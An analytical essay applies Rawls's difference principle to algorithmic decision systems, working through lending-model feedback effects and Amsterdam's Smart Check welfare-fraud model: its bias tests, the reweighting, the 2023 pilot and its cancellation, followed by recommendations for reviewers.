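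Rawls meant his difference principle for a society's main institutions taken together, which he called the basic structure. According to the Prindle Institute (2026), he included the constitution, the courts, property law, the economy and the family. On a strict reading, the principle doesn't apply to a single piece of lending software.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, disagrees. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argues that the basic structure consists of people and technology working together, and that AI now shapes important parts of it. Courts use risk scores to decide on bail, welfare offices use software to decide who gets support, and banks use it to decide who gets a mortgage.

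He gives two reasons, both from Rawls, why principles of justice should apply to such systems. The first is that a long series of deals, each acceptable on its own, can leave some people so poor that they have to take whatever terms the rich offer. Institutions have to correct this, and systems that allocate credit, insurance and social services now either help or make it worse. The second is that the principles cover anything that profoundly and pervasively affects people's life chances, as many of these systems do.

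If Gabriel is right, a system that makes the most disadvantaged people worse off in absolute terms fails, however efficient it is. A system should also make the worst-off as well off as they could be under any alternative design, not just better off than they are now. A government can't always make up for the harm afterwards through taxes and benefits. Rawls counted the social basis of self-respect among the goods that justice distributes, and a payment may not restore it to someone whom a system has treated as a suspect. Gabriel also thinks that whoever deploys such a system should test it first and explain its performance in ordinary language.

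Rawls's readers disagree about how far this reaches. Westerstrand (2024) explains in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* that some limit the basic structure to institutions with the legal power to coerce people, which leaves out private companies, while others include any institution with profound effects. She adds that Rawls's own remarks partly contradict each other. Westerstrand includes every organisation that provides or deploys AI. Gabriel is more cautious about systems such as search engines, though he thinks their makers still have a duty not to undermine just institutions.

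A city's welfare software is part of the basic structure on either reading, but Rawls judged institutions by their joint effect, so the software can't meet his test alone. Gabriel's wording is loose here. He first asks whether a system does the most it can for the least advantaged member "of that system", but a paragraph later he writes about the most disadvantaged member of society. In the health example, A is the least advantaged member of the system, while B is the most disadvantaged member of society.

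The second is closer to Rawls, and a developer can act on it without designing a whole society. She can use data on income, health and housing to identify who is worst off overall, then ask whether her system makes them better or worse off while other systems stay the same. Buijsman similarly identified a hospital's worst-off patients as the poorest rather than the sickest. Coordinating several systems, as in the example of the two programmes, is a job for a government.

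### Effects that arrive later

A test at launch describes people as they were before the system affected them. Gabriel quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's comparison with an engineer, whose studies don't change the bridge she examines. By contrast, a lender that labels a borrower a risk charges him more, which makes him more likely to default.

In 2018 Lydia Liu and colleagues published an influential model of such effects in lending. A borrower who repays gets a higher credit score and one who defaults gets a lower score, so a loan changes how lenders will treat the borrower next time. Suppose repaying adds 75 points and defaulting takes away 150:

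| Borrower's chance of repaying | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 |
| 80% | +30 |
| 70% | +7.5 |
| 60% | −15 |
| 50% | −37.5 |

A bank that earns 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default will lend only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying. If it relaxes this rule for a poorer group to equalise approval rates, the first extra borrowers' credit scores rise on average. Once it lends to people with less than a two-thirds chance of repaying, each new loan lowers the borrower's expected score. If the bank goes far enough, the group ends up with lower scores than under the original rule. The approval gap shrinks at every stage, so a reviewer who measured only the gap would report steady progress.

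*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) asks when a fairer policy is also better for the lender, once each policy has changed the people it deals with. Suppose an applicant has a 79% chance of repaying, and lending to her loses the bank 0.05 units on average. If repaying raises her chance of repaying a second loan to 85%, that loan would earn the bank 0.25 units on average. There is a 79% chance that she repays the first loan and gets the second, so the prospect of a second loan is worth about 0.20 units to the bank when it makes the first. Over the two years, the bank gains about 0.15 units on average by lending to someone it would have refused if it had considered only the first year.

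They prove a general version of this for a rule they call Rawlsian, which minimises the loss of the worse-served group. If lending to disadvantaged applicants at the bank's break-even point leaves them less costly to the bank than refusing them would, giving fairness too little weight is a mistake for both sides. For a rule that equalises the groups, the bank's gains on one group must also outweigh its losses on the other, because the rule may refuse more people in the advantaged group. On American credit-score data, small weights on fairness were the worse choice for everyone when the bank counted only the costs of the loans it made.

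This is encouraging for people who favour priority, since part of the apparent downside of helping the worse-served group may disappear with time. But the results depend on a simple model with two groups and a single score. One of its two fairness measures counts every refusal as a harm to the applicant, so it treats a loan that ruins someone as a benefit. Valdrighi and colleagues themselves point out that a bank that judges itself by accuracy can look better because its applicants are doing worse. If an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, the bank can't predict well whether she will. If she defaults and her chance falls to 10%, the bank can refuse her and be right nine times out of ten.

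### Amsterdam's aim

The case of a welfare model in Amsterdam shows that results are hard to check even for an organisation that tries. The fullest account is an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, also available as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit her home unannounced, and her payments may be delayed during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over this decision from caseworkers. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations.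 In one internal document, the city predicted that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The city had reason to be careful. The national government had resigned in 2021 after officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, of childcare benefit fraud.

The aim was partly good for applicants, since people paid by mistake may have to return the money and an unnecessary investigation hurts an honest person. But the aim was narrow, because the city was looking only for people who might be getting too much. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare and had not applied. Amsterdam already had a tool with a similar purpose. According to the Algorithm Register's *DIAfragma* entry,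 the city's poverty department has used it since July 2022 to help eligible households get onto low-income schemes. The city could therefore have considered de Zwart's alternative, which would probably have done more for the worst-off, many of whom never apply.

### The recipients' council

In autumn 2021, staff presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who advised the city. Two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the Council recommended stopping the project. It thought treating someone's year of birth as a risk factor was discriminatory, and that the model processed too much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on residents without enough transparency or democratic control.

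The city removed age and several other facts from the model and continued the project. On its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, it describes participation as crucial to the project. Recipients did change the design, which is more than most consultations achieve. But they had asked the city to stop, and the city had no procedure that would let their objection end the project. The Council also joined two years after the design began, when the goal was already settled. Elected councillors had even less influence, since they first heard about the pilot in March 2023, the month it was due to start.

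Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the Council would never have agreed because "there was too much emotion in that group". But the Council's members knew things the city had not measured. Anke van der Vliet, who had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s, told the reporters that recipients had always said the existing process was discriminatory. When the city tested its caseworkers, it found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men.

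### The first test and the correction

Smart Check scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and postcode. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model whose workings staff could follow.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the original model:

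| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of its flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share it flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the third measure and everyone else worse by the others. The city chose the second measure, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. This measure at least reflects a harm that people suffer.

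However, the rule could be satisfied while honest non-Dutch applicants still faced a higher risk of a wrong flag. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the others had nothing to investigate. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of each group, as the rule would allow, an honest Dutch applicant would have had about a 26% chance of a wrong flag, and an honest non-Dutch applicant about 35%. City staff decided which applications were worth investigating, and the city admitted that their labels were subjective, so the difference between 53% and 40% may partly reflect bias.

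In May 2022 the city tried the model on about a year of recent applications. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

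The city then reweighted the training records, the method that Ionescu and colleagues found could harm a sicker minority. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from Westerners. It did the reverse for applications that didn't deserve investigation. Dutch and non-Dutch applicants became about equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

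This fixed the gap the city was looking at but widened others. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than people without children, and that gap grew too. The city told the reporters that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. That was a serious omission in a welfare system, where delayed payments also hurt applicants' children. De Zwart had also warned that equal results by nationality might hide unequal results for migrant women, and nobody published figures for that group.

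The city's rule also allowed levelling down, in this case by wrongly flagging more Dutch people, who were themselves poor enough to ask for welfare. Capping wrong flags for every group at or below the caseworkers' figures would have guarded against that.

### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, but according to city documents it began in April. The reporters found that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had, though the aim was to flag fewer, and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were also more likely than others to be wrongly flagged.

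The model probably produced the extra flags because more than half of its training records were cases worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. This mismatch would have led it to overestimate how many people needed investigating. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have solved this by raising the score at which the model flagged someone, but it found the reversed bias harder to explain.

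The gap may be partly due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 10% of people, a gap as large as 22% would appear almost one time in five even if the model treated men and women identically. If it wrongly flagged 20%, such a gap would appear about one time in twenty. The pilot was too small to show reliably whether the model was biased by gender.

The city describes the pilot differently, writing on its research site that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer wrong flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The reporters' evidence is better documented, because they published detailed figures and the city's page gives none. But neither account can be fully convincing. The city had measured its caseworkers before the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports notes that the model replaced their first decision during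 it, so nobody knew whom they would have flagged among the same applicants.

### The decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a model with enormous bias. Some of the team wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, and one councillor wondered how many people the city could have hired with that money to talk to recipients instead.

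If the reporters are right, stopping the model was correct whether or not it was biased. A model that leads to more investigations but uncovers hardly anything extra is bad for both applicants and the city, and an official who counted everyone equally would have stopped it too. If the city's own account is right, the decision is less clear-cut. Fewer honest people were being investigated, and the city gave up that benefit because it could not be certain that the model didn't discriminate.

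The city never required its caseworkers to pass that test. When the pilot ended, they went back to making the decision themselves, although the city's earlier analysis had found them biased in the same direction as the model in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". He had a point, but it is a stronger reason to examine the caseworkers than to keep the model. The city promised a report on bias in its human process but had postponed it several times by the time of the investigation.

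Amsterdam deserves credit for testing honestly, publishing so much and stopping. It chose its goal less well, and it never measured what its applicants gained or lost.

### What a reviewer should ask for

The most important thing to measure is what happened to people. For Smart Check, the city would have had to record how many days each applicant waited for money, how many gave up, how many lost benefits they were entitled to, and how many later had to repay. A reviewer should see these figures for each group and separately for the poorest applicants, including the actual levels as well as the gaps between groups. She should ask for them again after a year or so, since debts take time to appear. The city also needed to follow a random sample of people the model had not flagged, because the 125 people it hoped to keep out of debt would mostly have been people the old process missed.

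These figures mean little without the same figures for the previous process. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2025) makes this comparison central to his advice in *The Limits of Ethical AI*, a post on Amsterdam. He would assign a value to each good and bad outcome, aim to do better than the existing procedure, and compensate people the system wrongly classifies. One of his readers replied that compensation is appealing but unrealistic, and that a single measure of value can hide the trade-offs. That is a fair worry about large or disputed harms, but a city could automatically pay a fixed sum to anyone whose welfare payment was delayed by a groundless investigation.

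The best comparison would send half the applications, chosen at random, to caseworkers and half to the model. If the city worried about harming people, caseworkers could make all the decisions while the model scored the same applications in the background. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between wrong-flag rates of 10% and 12%, the city would have needed about 3,800 people in each group, nearly five times the size of its pilot. If the pilot lasted three months, the extra year that some of the team wanted would have provided roughly that number.

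Appeals are useful evidence, but misleading if a reviewer only counts them. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 200 people in a well-educated group and 300 in a poorer one. If 40% of those refused in the first group appeal and 10% in the second, the office will receive 80 appeals from the first group and 30 from the second, and will conclude that the first has the bigger problem. The designers of Kenya's health premiums made the same mistake when they relied on poor people to appeal. A reviewer should therefore ask how many people appealed, how many won and how long it took, and ask staff to recheck a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

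She should also ask which other systems the same people depend on. A three-week delay may barely affect one applicant and cause another to miss the rent. The welfare office's records won't show this difference, but asking a sample of applicants would.

Outside reviewers often can't see personal records. In Amsterdam, Lighthouse Reports instead sent its tests to the city, whose staff ran them on the real data and returned only totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first arrangement of its kind that the newsroom knows of. It requires trust because the city could have invented the numbers, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. A regulator with the power to inspect the records could rule out invented numbers.

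Finally, the organisation should write down before launch what would make it switch the system off. Amsterdam could have promised to stop if, after three months, the model was flagging more people than the caseworkers had, or if the rate of wrong flags in any listed group was clearly higher than the caseworkers' rate. On the reporters' figures, the first condition alone would have ended the pilot, without anyone having to agree on the correct definition of bias. Setting conditions in advance also protects a good system from being dropped because of a single alarming headline.

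The condition should name the person who can act on it and the process that will take over. It should also require the organisation to correct its public claims. The city last changed the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check in September 2025. The entry marks the model as out of use, but still lists among its advantages that the model judges applications better than staff do and treats almost all groups more equally.
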